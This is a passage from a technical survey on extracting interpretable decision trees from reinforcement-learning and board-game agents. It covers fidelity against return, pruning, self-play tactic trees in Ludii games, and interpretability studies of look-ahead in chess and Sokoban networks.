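These results are a good reason to deploy a directly trained tree instead of a network. The tree is then the controller itself, so there is no need to measure its fidelity. But it does not explain an existing network, because it was not trained to match that network's choices.

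One OMDT experiment gives a rough measure of this difference. On a navigation task with 125 states, a program that copies a policy exactly needed 68 tests to reproduce the optimal policy, while OMDT earned the same return with seven. Most of the larger tree therefore describes choices the teacher makes that aren't needed to earn that return, though someone investigating the teacher may need to know about them.

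A model copied from a network can also reveal the network's weaknesses. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues extracted rules from a network and mirrored them, so that a rule for leaning left became one for leaning right. They then used the mirrored rule instead of the network in the matching states. On a task with two linked pendulums, the best such change increased the network's return by 5%. The network had evidently handled one side worse than the other, which a tree trained directly on the task could not have shown.

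### Pruning a copied tree

Another approach is to train a large tree to copy the teacher, then prune it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, began with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and compared three ways of shrinking them. One limits the depth, and another turns a node into a leaf once most of its examples share an action. The third, which they found best on most tasks, runs the tree, counts the visits to each node and removes the least visited ones.

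A rarely visited node may handle a critical state, so the third method measures the return after every cut. If the return falls too far, the method restores the nodes, halves the batch and tries again until it has isolated the nodes whose removal causes the drop. Two settings control the permitted loss. With a starting return of 200 and settings of 5% and 80%, each cut may lower the return by up to 10 points, and the return may never fall below 160.

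The return did not always fall steadily as trees shrank. On a spacecraft-landing task with continuous actions, the full tree of 1,024 leaves averaged 237, about 90% of the teacher's return. The average fell to 164 at 126 leaves but rose to 206 at 32 leaves. The 32-leaf tree thus kept most of the full tree's return with 97% fewer leaves, though returns varied so much between episodes that some of the rise from 164 may be noise.

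Pruning can't repair a poor copy of the teacher. Before any cuts, the 1,024-leaf tree for the half-cheetah earned a return of 5,023, against the teacher's 8,898. The method also accepts cuts based on return, without checking whether the tree still agrees with the teacher, so the tree can gradually stop explaining the teacher and become a replacement for it. On the discrete-action version of the landing task, the tree averaged 233 before pruning and the teacher 149, so the two must already have behaved differently in ways that affected the return.

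### Fidelity, return and human readers

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) measured both fidelity and return for trees copied from agents that play from images. The program condenses each stack of four Atari frames into 16 numbers. It records the teacher's states and actions over 1,000 episodes and fits three kinds of surrogate to them: a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the features and picks the most probable action. It also estimates how much each feature contributes to the teacher's decisions, but does not use these estimates to train the surrogates.

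On *Ms. Pac-Man*, the trees matched the returns of two teachers almost exactly. A third teacher took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf copied it perfectly. Like Craven's elevator results, this case shows why a fidelity score needs a baseline. On *Road Runner*, the trees achieved 99% and 103% of the returns of two teachers.

The trees did worse at landing a spacecraft, where they kept between 46% and 82% of the teacher's return. With a deep Q-network as the teacher, fidelity and return even pointed in opposite directions:

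| Surrogate | Fidelity | Return, compared with the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is sensible for choosing a controller, but a surrogate with twice the teacher's return is suspect as an explanation of the teacher, because it must behave differently. Neither surrogate in the table explains this network convincingly.

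The project also included a study with 50 people. In four questions, they saw states from *Ms. Pac-Man* along with a decision tree and had to work out which action the tree would choose. Their answers and response times were recorded, and afterwards they rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

The design supports a much narrower conclusion. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action, so it tested whether people could follow the tree, not whether they understood the agent. It covered one game and one tree, and did not compare the tree with any other kind of explanation. The published tree stops at depth 3 for legibility, but the returns are for the full tree. The four questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree first tests feature 13, so it is unclear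 how anyone could have traced a path from those values.

The features have no meaning a person could recognise. In one worked example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the tree picks action 7. A language model asked to explain this decision could only repeat which thresholds the features had passed, which doesn't tell a reader whether a ghost was nearby. In the landing task, by contrast, the first test is on vertical speed, and a reader can see why that might lead to firing the main engine. Both trees have short paths, so counting leaves would not reveal this difference.

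*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a larger study, which tested trees, program code and two forms of text on 231 participants. Trees helped participants predict an agent's decisions more accurately, but participants preferred using the text. People with little background in computer science, however, predicted the agent's actions better from a modified text explanation than from the tree.

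## Trees extracted from self-play in board games, 2019 to 2023

An agent that balances a pole needs only two actions, push left and push right, so each leaf of a tree can specify one of them. Board games have many more. AlphaZero's chess network has outputs for 4,672 conceivable moves, so a tree with one move per leaf would need at least 4,672 leaves to play them all, and some of its paths would be at least 13 tests long. The legal moves also change every turn, and because each leaf covers many positions, its move may be legal in only some of them.

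A tree that tests specific squares also has to learn the same pattern separately for each part of the board. Tic-tac-toe has eight lines, and the gap can be at any of the three squares in each, so there are 24 ways to complete a line. The tree has to handle all 24 cases, although a person needs only one rule.

In *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2023) proposed trees that take a position and a candidate move as input and rate the move. To play, the program runs the tree once for every legal move and compares the ratings. The tree can therefore handle any number of moves, and the program never rates an illegal one.

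### State-action features

Each test in such a tree is a state-action feature, a yes-or-no question about a position and a candidate move. For example, a feature might be active when the move places a piece between two friendly pieces. The program also tries rotated and reflected versions of each pattern, so four patterns cover all 24 ways to complete a line in tic-tac-toe. There is one pattern for each combination of gap position (end or middle) and line direction (diagonal or not).

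Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019) had already grown trees of this form from a few demonstrations of six grid games, in *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*. (This is Tom Silver, not the David Silver of AlphaZero.) They treated each demonstrated move as a positive example and every other move in the same position as a negative one, then ran an ordinary tree learner. Some of the negative labels were wrong, because a position can have several good moves, but policies learned from five or fewer demonstrations still solved every test case in all six games. The final agent combined 25 weighted policies, so there was no single tree to read, and the demonstrations came from an expert instead of self-play.

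A tree that rates moves using state-action features also takes more work to read than one that names a move. To predict the agent's move, a reader has to follow a path for each legal move instead of a single path, and a chess position often has 30 or more legal moves. Such a tree is easier to use as a set of tips about good and bad moves. This is close to what Soemers and colleagues wanted, which was basic advice for beginners, perhaps for automatically written game manuals.

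### A linear teacher

This work is part of the Digital Ludeme Project at Maastricht University, which studies traditional games, including some whose rules are only partly known. The teacher is not a deep network, because the project's software, Ludii, contains more than 1,000 games, and training a deep network for each would take too much computation. The group has connected Ludii to deep self-play training (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames*), but each game then needs a network with its own input and output shapes.

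The cheaper teacher is a linear policy. It multiplies each feature φᵢ, which is 0 or 1, by a learned weight θᵢ and adds up the results to give the move a score called a logit:

z(s, a) = Σᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(s, a).

It then turns the logits of all the legal moves into probabilities:

π(s, a) = e^z(s,a) / Σ_b e^z(s,b).

Suppose one move has a logit of 3 and the four other legal moves have logits of 0. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, the first move gets a probability of 20.1/24.1, or about 0.83. Each of the others gets about 0.04.

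*Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) describes the training procedure. The program starts with 72 to 452 simple features, depending on the game. Each checks one condition near the move, such as whether a neighbouring square is empty. After every game of self-play, the program combines existing features into up to two new ones, favouring combinations that correlate with the policy's remaining errors. Over 200 games, this can add up to 400 features.

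The rest of the loop resembles AlphaZero's, with the linear policy learning to match the search's visit counts. To estimate the value of a position, the search plays each simulation to the end of the game rather than using a network, choosing moves at random half the time and from the policy the other half. The search has one second per move, and training stops after 200 games or 24 hours on two processor cores, a tiny fraction of the computation AlphaZero used.

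The group chose this design partly for readability. *Strategic Features for General Games* (Browne, Soemers and Piette, 2021) lists the chance to explain strategy in human terms among the design's benefits. In its earliest experiments, reported in *Biasing MCTS with Features for General Games* (2019), the group sought to improve standard MCTS players after at most 300 training games, rather than to reach the highest playing strength.

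### Why the weights alone are hard to read

A person could in principle read a linear policy directly as a list of features and weights, but in practice the list has several hundred entries, many of which overlap. If two features are always active together, weights of 3 and 0 give exactly the same policy as weights of 1 and 2, or 5 and −2. In the last case, a reader might conclude that the second feature describes bad moves, when its weight only cancels part of the first feature's weight.

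Some overlaps are logical, since a combined feature can be active only when the features it combines are active too. Others come from the rules of the game. Chess pawns move diagonally only when they capture, so "this pawn moves diagonally" and "this pawn moves diagonally onto an enemy piece" are the same feature except in the rare en passant capture. In Breakthrough, the two features differ because pieces can also move diagonally to empty squares.

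Self-play creates a third kind of overlap, which depends on how the agents play. MCTS players nearly always open tic-tac-toe in the centre, because that gives the best chance of beating a random opponent. Every other square touches the centre, so the second player's first move in the training games is nearly always next to an opposing piece. After a corner opening, five of the eight remaining squares don't touch the opponent's piece, but this position rarely appears in the training games. The learner therefore has little evidence of whether touching an opposing piece is good, bad or irrelevant at that point.

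A small tree avoids much of the clutter because it tests only a few features, but the ambiguity remains. When two features nearly always agree in the training games, the tree learner may choose either one, and a reader cannot tell from the tree that the other would have fitted the data just as well.

### Ways to rate a move

Soemers and colleagues tried several outputs for the leaves, trading accuracy for readability. The most direct version is the logit tree, a regression tree fitted to the teacher's logits. The agent converts the tree's outputs for all the legal moves into probabilities using the teacher's formula.

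A single logit is hard to interpret because a value of 3 could belong to the best move or the worst, depending on the other moves in that position. The ratio between two moves' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, and it grows exponentially with that difference. A move whose logit is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose logit is higher by 3 is about 20 times as likely.

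The three-class tree gives a plainer answer. It estimates whether a move is among the best 25% of legal moves, among the worst 25%, or in between. To play, the agent chooses moves in proportion to

P(top 25%) × (1 − P(bottom 25%)).

The tree learner treats the classes as unordered labels, so a leaf can give a move a 50% chance of being in the top class and a 50% chance of being in the bottom class. This may summarize the examples accurately, but it doesn't help a player decide whether to make the move.

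The best-action tree gives one number between 0 and 1. Its training target is the teacher's probability for the move, divided by the highest probability of any move in that position:

target(s, a) = π(s, a) / max_b π(s, b).

If the teacher gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the targets are 1, 0.8 and 0.2. Soemers and colleagues considered two simpler targets and rejected both. Labelling the best move 1 and all the others 0 would give the second and third moves the same target, although the second is four times as probable. Using the raw probabilities would make moves look worse in positions with many alternatives. The best of 50 moves might have a probability of only 0.1, while the worse of two might have 0.3.

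These targets preserve the original move probabilities. The agent plays moves in proportion to the tree's outputs, so outputs of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, divided by their total of 2, give back 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. However, small errors on bad moves can greatly change how the agent plays, even when the squared error is tiny. Suppose a position has one excellent move with an output of 1 and 100 bad moves whose outputs should be almost 0. If the tree gives each bad move 0.02, the agent plays the excellent move only a third of the time.

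The last type is a chain-shaped best-action tree. A successful test always leads to a leaf, so only a failed test can lead to another test. For example, the tree might read "if the move does this, rate it 0.9; otherwise, if it does that, rate it 0.1". A reader doesn't need to remember the failed tests. A chain of depth 5 uses at most 5 features, while an ordinary tree of that depth can use 31 and the full linear policy can use between 472 and 852, depending on the game.

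Soemers and colleagues grew the chains in two ways. The symmetric version chooses each test by the total squared error on both sides of the split, as usual. The asymmetric version counts only the error among the moves that pass the test, so that each rule is reliable when it applies.

### Copying visit counts copies exploration

An MCTS player has to spend some of its simulations on bad moves to find out that they are bad. AlphaZero-style training then uses the visit counts as targets for the policy. Suppose a search gives three moves 600, 160 and 40 of its 800 visits and values them at 0.6, 0.5 and −0.8. A policy that matches the counts will choose the third move one time in 20, even though the search has shown that it probably loses.

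Copying the search's exploration is useful if the policy will guide another search, which also needs to explore, but it is a drawback if people will read the policy as advice. *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes Tree-Search Policy Gradients (TSPG), an objective that uses the search's values instead of its visit counts.

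The objective imagines a game in which the policy chooses a single move and MCTS chooses all the moves before and after it. The policy should make its one move in a way that gives MCTS the best expected result. In symbols, it maximises

Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(s, a) Q(s, a),

where d(s) measures how often MCTS reaches state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if MCTS plays on after move a. In the example, matching the visit counts gives an expected value of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−0.8) = 0.51. Always playing the first move gives 0.60, so the objective has no reason to keep any probability on the other two.

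An ordinary policy-gradient method would also discourage exploration, but it would value each move by how well the policy itself could play afterwards. A simple linear policy might then learn to avoid a strong move because it cannot handle the positions that follow. Avoiding the move makes sense for a policy that has to play alone, such as a tree that cannot follow up a rook sacrifice. Soemers and colleagues wanted to extract strategy, so they preferred a policy that selects the strong move even if it would play badly later.

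The new objective has a practical flaw. For this kind of policy, the push on a move's logit is

π(s, a) × (Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where V(s) is the policy's average value in that position. If the policy has already learned to give a move almost no probability, the push is close to zero, however good the move is. This happened in Yavalath, where a player wins by making four in a row but loses by making three in a row first. Patterns for three in a row are simpler, so training often discovers them first and gives them negative weights. A move that completes four in a row also contains three in a row. By the time the program finds the winning pattern, the policy almost never plays the winning move. With a probability of 0.001, a value of 1 and an average of 0, the push is only 0.001.

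Training on visit counts doesn't have this problem, because the training signal for each move is the search's probability minus the policy's. If the search gives the winning move 90% of its visits and the policy gives it almost no probability, the signal is about 0.9. The 2019 method therefore trains one set of weights on visit counts and adds to it a second set trained on the new objective.

The researchers compared TSPG policies with policies trained on visit counts in nine games, with Hex on two board sizes, and repeated each training run five times. Without search, the TSPG policies were always at least as strong, and in some games much stronger. They also concentrated more of their probability on one or a few moves. Their feature weights were more spread out, which makes it easier to rank the features by importance. Adding a second set of weights trained on visit counts gave a smaller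 benefit, so extra training alone does not explain the difference.

Sharpening the visit counts with a lower temperature would be a simpler remedy, but the experiments did not test this. Exploration may also be only part of the problem. In most games, the policy trained on visit counts spread its probability more widely than the search it was copying, perhaps because its features could not distinguish some good moves from bad ones.

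When the researchers used the stronger policies for the simulated games inside MCTS, the search played as well as or worse than it did with the weaker ones. On the larger Hex board, it beat a standard MCTS player in 71% of games with a stronger policy, compared with 86.5% with a policy trained on visit counts. A policy that is better for producing an explanation may therefore not be better for use in a playing program.

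### Trees in 43 games

The 2023 study tested all the tree types in 43 games. Thirteen were small, with at most 11 playable positions on the board, such as tic-tac-toe and Three Men's Morris. The other 30 included chess, Go, Hex, Reversi and the Royal Game of Ur. For each game, Soemers and colleagues built 60 trees, one for each combination of tree type, teacher and maximum depth. There were five tree types, counting the two kinds of chain separately. One teacher was trained on visit counts and the other with TSPG, and the maximum depths were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10.

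In each game, the trees played against the other trees, a random player and both full linear policies. The small games also included UCT, a standard MCTS player that works without prior training and searches for one second per move. Every agent in the small games played 50 matches against each of the 63 others, and a draw counted as half a win. The tournament in the larger games was similar but left out UCT, which would have taken too much computing time.

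Deeper trees generally played better. For TSPG teachers, logit trees ranked first on average in the small games, followed by three-class trees, best-action trees, symmetric chains and asymmetric chains. Each type in this list has a simpler output or tree shape than the one before it, so the more readable trees played worse on average. The differences among the first three types were small, and the order changed from game to game. The larger games gave a similar ranking with wider gaps.

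The one exception was with teachers trained on visit counts, where three-class trees beat logit trees. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the coarser output prevents the tree from fitting noise. Another possible reason is that logit trees waste splits on differences between positions that don't affect the choice of move. Adding 10 to every logit in a position leaves the policy unchanged, but a regression tree is still trained to predict the shift. Three-class labels avoid this problem because they depend only on how moves rank within a position.

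The teacher's training objective often affected playing strength more than the size of the tree did. In the larger games, some single-test trees trained to imitate a TSPG teacher played about as well as depth-10 trees trained to imitate a teacher that had learned from visit counts. This is strong evidence that much of what the deeper trees learned from visit counts was of little use for playing without search.

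Logit trees came close to the playing strength of the full policies while using far fewer features. However, 60 of the 63 agents in the larger games were trees from the same experiment, and none of the agents used search, so a high win rate against these opponents does not imply good play in chess or Go.

The study also doesn't report fidelity, so the results show that the trees kept useful tactics but not how closely they matched the teacher. The trees learned only from positions that the MCTS players reached in self-play, without any correction like DAgger's.

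### Small trees as guides for a search

Soemers and colleagues also used the trees to guide MCTS, which is a more practical test of whether a few features are enough. In each of the 30 larger games, a guided player played 150 matches against UCT, and both had one second per move. The teachers were policies trained on visit counts, because earlier results had shown that TSPG policies made no better guides. The table gives the guided player's win rate. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

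| Guide | Median | Interquartile mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit tree, depth 1 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Logit tree, depth 3 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Logit tree, depth 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Logit tree, depth 10 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Three-class tree, depth 1 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Three-class tree, depth 3 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Three-class tree, depth 4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Three-class tree, depth 10 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
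| Full linear policy | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Trees of depth 3 or 4 did best overall, and even a single test helped. The full policy's median was about as good as that of the small logit trees, but its mean was about 0.1 lower, probably because it did very badly in a minority of games.

The small trees probably have an advantage because they are faster to evaluate. The players had a fixed amount of time, and checking hundreds of features for every move leaves less of it for simulations. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the quality of the advice, but Soemers and colleagues had measured the effect of speed in 2022. They gave four MCTS players the same features and policy and changed only the method for checking the features. Against the other three, the player with the slowest method won 35% to 38% of its games on average, and the player with their standard fast method won 58%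 to 62%. Using fewer features should also help by saving time. The small trees' advantage is therefore good evidence that they select useful features, but it does not mean that they represent the teacher better than larger trees do.

### What the tic-tac-toe and Hex trees test

Soemers and colleagues examined some of the trees by hand to see whether they made sense. Two tic-tac-toe trees for the first player have only one test each. The logit tree recommends blocking two of the opponent's pieces in a line by playing next to them. It covers rows and columns but not diagonals, and it misses blocks where the gap is in the middle. The pattern also requires a position beyond the recommended square to be off the board. This is always true on a 3 × 3 board, so the condition only makes the rule harder to read.

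The best-action tree uses a different feature, recommending a square that has empty squares at two opposite diagonal corners. Only the centre can satisfy this on a 3 × 3 board, so the rule amounts to "play in the centre". The rule would fail to recommend the centre if pieces occupied two corners on the same side, but this rarely happens in the training games because the players take the centre first. Nothing in the self-play games therefore favoured a simpler description of the centre.

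Both rules are sensible, and a beginner could use either. But the choice of output type affected the explanation even in this tiny game, because a reader who saw only one tree would take the main lesson to be "block" or "take the centre", depending on the tree.

The trees for Hex are harder to interpret. In this game, two players take turns filling cells on a board of 11 × 11 hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The first test in the logit trees is whether a move is in the second ring of cells from the edge. With only this test, the tree gives such moves a logit of 4.16 and all others 25.86. The difference of 21.7 makes a move in the second ring nearly three billion times less likely than any other, which in practice rules out 32 of the 121 cells. Soemers and colleagues know of no strategic reason for this and suspect that the rule is an artefact of the weak MCTS players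 used in training.

The three-class tree for Hex first tests whether a move avoids the edges that the opponent is trying to connect.

| Estimated probability | Move avoids those edges | Move is on those edges |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25% | 0.02 | 0.00041 |
| Middle | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Bottom 25% | 0.00037 | 0.07 |

A reader of these leaves would conclude that nearly every move is average, which Soemers and colleagues call questionable advice for humans. But the agent's formula for choosing moves gives a weight of about 0.02 to a move that avoids the edges and about 0.0004 to one on the edges. The agent is therefore roughly 50 times more likely to play a given move that avoids the edges, a preference that depends on the smallest numbers in the table. The figures are also odd because about a quarter of all moves should belong to the top class by definition, yet the share is 2% or less at both leaves.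 The study does not explain this difference.

The best-action tree for Hex is the most convincing of the three. Its first feature is a move between two opposing pieces that might otherwise connect later. This resembles, at longer range, the well-known tactic of intruding into a "bridge", a pair of pieces with two empty cells through which they can connect. The tree rates matching moves 0.22 and all others 0.01. If one of 100 legal moves matches, the agent plays it with a probability of only 0.22/(0.22 + 99 × 0.01), or about 0.18, although a person would probably read the ratings as a firm recommendation. The other two types of tree also use this feature, but further down.

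### Trees that could not punish weak play

In three of the 13 small games, nearly all the agents played about equally well, and deeper trees were no better. One of these games, Alquerque de Tres, ends in a draw after six moves if both sides play perfectly. Another, Ho-Bag Gonu, never ends under perfect play, and a player can win only after the opponent makes several mistakes.

The third was a version of Mu Torere with a translation error in its rules that let the first player win in one move. The MCTS players always found this win, so the second player never had a turn during training, and the program learned no features and no tree for that player.

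In all three games, sufficiently deep trees played optimally against UCT but did not learn to exploit the mistakes of weaker opponents. Strong players rarely make such mistakes against each other, so the self-play games contained few chances to learn how to exploit them. Copying probably did not cause the weakness, because most of the policies performed at a similar level. The weakness is a serious gap in a tree meant to teach beginners, who mostly face opponents who make mistakes.

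Soemers and colleagues suggest adding exploration to self-play, which is compatible with their argument against copying visit counts. The teacher sees more kinds of position when the training games include unusual moves, and the target in each position can still be the best move. The same group's TSPG objective removes exploration only from the targets.

### From linear policies to deep networks

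A linear policy is an unusually convenient teacher for these trees because it already has a list of readable features, and the tree can test the same features that determine the policy's choice. But the policy adds up the weights of every active feature, while the tree checks a few features in order. A deep network has no list of readable features, so someone has to supply them, and the network may not use them.

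Literature searches found no decision tree extracted from an AlphaZero-type deep network, although one may exist. *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming* (Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 study as the closest work to its own. The 2025 paper's trees test features found by genetic programming and copy minimax players, which choose moves by searching ahead and do not learn.

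Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used decision trees to describe individual neurons in a deep network trained on Othello. The network has 25 million parameters and predicts legal moves from sequences of random legal moves, but it did not learn to win. For each neuron, they grew a separate regression tree of depth 4 to predict the neuron's activity, rather than the network's choices, from the board, the last move and the pieces it flipped. In one layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

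The researchers then replaced such neurons with their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. In another test, they used the trees to find neurons linked to one pattern that makes a move legal, then switched those neurons off. Excluding squares near the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. This is better evidence of how the network works internally than matching outputs would be, but 7.7% is a small share, which suggests that other parts of the network do the same job.

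A decision tree can capture the legality of Othello moves more easily than the play of a self-play agent. Whether a move is legal depends on a few exact patterns on the current board, which a short tree can state completely. A self-play agent also has to judge which legal move is best, and no comparably short rule for that is known in Othello, chess or Go.

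## What a copied tree leaves out when the agent searches, 2020 to 2026

When an agent searches before each move, a decision tree can be fitted to the network's prior, the visit counts after a stated number of simulations, or the move the agent finally plays. These targets can favor different moves in the same position, so trees fitted to different targets can give a reader conflicting advice.

### One position, three targets

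In an invented chess position, White has three candidate moves: capturing an undefended pawn with a rook that guards the back rank, pushing a pawn to give the king an escape square, or retreating a knight. The network's priors for these moves are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The capture loses. Black can put the queen on the back rank with check, White's other rook has to take it, and Black's rook recaptures with checkmate. Giving up a queen is usually a bad idea, so the network assigns Black's reply a low prior and the search takes a while to try it. Suppose the positions after the capture evaluate to 0.5 on average until the search finds the sacrifice, and to −1 from then on. The pawn push averages 0.30 and the knight retreat 0.24. With c = 1, AlphaZero's selection formula then produces roughly these numbers:

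| | Capture | Pawn push | Knight retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Visits after 87 simulations | 76 | 9 | 2 |
| Visits after 800 simulations | 100 | 660 | 40 |
| Share of visits after 800 simulations | 0.125 | 0.825 | 0.05 |
| Move played after 800 simulations | no | yes | no |

After 87 simulations the agent would still play the capture, and a tree fitted to the visit counts at that point would give that move even more weight than the prior does.

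Suppose the training games contain many positions like this one, since one is not enough to grow a tree, and the tree rates moves by state-action features. A tree fitted to the prior would probably test first whether a move captures an undefended piece, and rate such moves 0.60. A tree fitted to the 800-simulation counts would test whether a move gives a shut-in king an escape square, and rate such moves 0.825. A tree fitted to the moves played could use the same test and output yes or no.

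None of these trees contains the refutation, because the queen check, the forced capture and the mate occur in later positions, which the trees do not receive as input. The test for an escape square hints at danger on the back rank, but the reader would still have to find the mate.

The visit counts are also misleading about the rejected moves. They rank the capture above the knight retreat, although the capture loses by force and the retreat doesn't. Most of the capture's 100 visits came before the search found the sacrifice. Its average evaluation has the same problem:

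(76 × 0.5 + 24 × (−1)) / 100 = 0.14.

This is a positive score for a lost position. If someone used these averages as Q-values to find critical states, they would calculate a gap of 0.16 between the pawn push and the capture, when the real gap is 1.30. The refutation is clear only one level down, in the search's record of Black's replies.

### Predicting a move without its reasons

A static tree cannot explain the reasons a search finds for choosing a move. Even a test such as "Black has a forced mate after this move" would give only the result of a search, as some of Shapiro's attributes do.

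Despite this argument, the planner's move is still a predictable function of the network's input when the number of simulations and the random seed are fixed and each search starts afresh. A decision tree can reproduce that function on any finite set of inputs if its tests can distinguish them. The practical questions are how large the tree has to be and which features it needs. Shapiro's pawn endgame is an encouraging case, because a few attributes replaced a nine-ply search.

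Randomness limits how closely a deterministic surrogate can match a planner. Baier and Kaisers (2020) point out in *Towards Explainable MCTS* that different runs of the same search on the same problem may build different search trees and reach different decisions. If a planner chooses each of two moves half the time in some position, no deterministic surrogate can match it there more than half the time. This limit comes from the random choice, so it would also apply to an agent that chose randomly without looking ahead.

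### Networks that learn to look ahead

A neural network without search is a static function too, and some networks choose moves that seem to require calculation. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built like AlphaZero. Its network has a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess when it plays without search, choosing each move in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network considers future moves internally. The original network received earlier boards as well as the current one, and they fine-tuned it to take only the current board. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up that used the same fine-tuned version, reports that it performs as well as the original.

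The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Every layer has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can measure how much each square matters to the final choice.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles that have a single winning first move and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook mates on h4. The knight never touches h4, but if the network picks the knight move because of the mate, its numbers for h4 should affect its choice.

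To test this, they made a copy of each position with a small change, such as an added or removed piece. They chose changes that greatly altered the strong network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. Then, using a technique called activation patching, they ran the strong network on the original position and overwrote its numbers for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered copy.

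In layer 10, overwriting the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Of the 61 squares other than this one, the first move's landing square and the altered square, the most influential in each puzzle reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% only to about 37%.

They also found a likely route for this information. The network is a transformer, which passes information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often connects the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe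 trained on the network's activations predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead in the positions tested, because the interventions changed the network's choice rather than only showing a correlation. It is less clear how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play, since the puzzles were selected to be hard to solve by pattern alone. In 83% of them, Black's reply lands on the same square as White's first move, usually to take a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

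For tree extraction, the result weakens the distinction between an intuitive prior and a calculating search. A tree fitted to the prior may already be copying the results of look-ahead inside the network, with no search tree to check them against. The result also shows that a function of the current board can find the first move of a combination, but that function has 109 million parameters, so this is no evidence that a readable tree could do the same.

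In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a case that is easier to interpret. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has a three-layer recurrent network, which keeps a memory between moves and runs three times before every move. It has no model of the game and no search procedure.

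The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for such plans one square at a time, asking from which direction, if any, the agent would step onto the square again, and in which direction, if any, it would push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers (up, down, left, right or never), and the correct one is known only after the episode ends.

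For each question, the researchers trained a linear probe, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the 32 numbers that a layer holds for the square. The probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a plan itself, but it still did far better than a probe given the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes one was missing.

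The paths also changed as the network computed. In one puzzle, the network replaced a shorter route that couldn't work with a longer one that could. Some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, with several developing at once. When Bush and colleagues altered the plans inside the network, they could steer the agent into forming and carrying out different ones, so the arrows reflect plans that influence its moves.

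A surrogate tree that maps Sokoban boards to actions would leave out all of these arrows, although they are the closest thing the agent has to reasons. It would also leave out the agent's memory. This kind of agent does better when it gets extra computation before moving, which suggests that it can choose different actions on the same board depending on how far its plan has developed.

### Asking the search tree

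A planner that searches explicitly already records the possible futures that a copied tree leaves out. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers proposed making that record the subject of the explanation. They argued that a summary of a whole policy is too general for many purposes. A chess student, for example, wants to know why the tutor recommends a particular move, not how it plays chess in general. Highlighting the squares that most influenced the decision is not enough, because it doesn't show what could happen next. A raw search tree gives too much detail, and its thousands of nodes make it hard to debug even for the person who designed the search.

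Their toolset for MCTS has two basic operations. The first simplifies the search tree to a few relevant moves and positions. The second summarises each remaining branch by how often its simulations reached outcomes that mean something to a player, such as the loss of a particular piece. Baier and Kaisers implemented it for Connect Four and Breakthrough, with commands that a user can enter after a search:

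- "explain decision" shows the expected continuation and the main alternatives, then compares the recommended move with all the others. In Breakthrough, for example, it shows how the move changes each piece's chance of capture.
- "why not", followed by a move, compares that move with the recommended one.
- "explore" lets the user walk through the search tree and ask the same questions about later positions.

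Other commands change the search. "Think about" makes the program spend more simulations on a move the user names. "Expect response" makes it assume a particular reply to a given move and search again, which is useful when the user already knows a refutation. With "search together", the program stops at important future positions and prompts the user to decide what to do.

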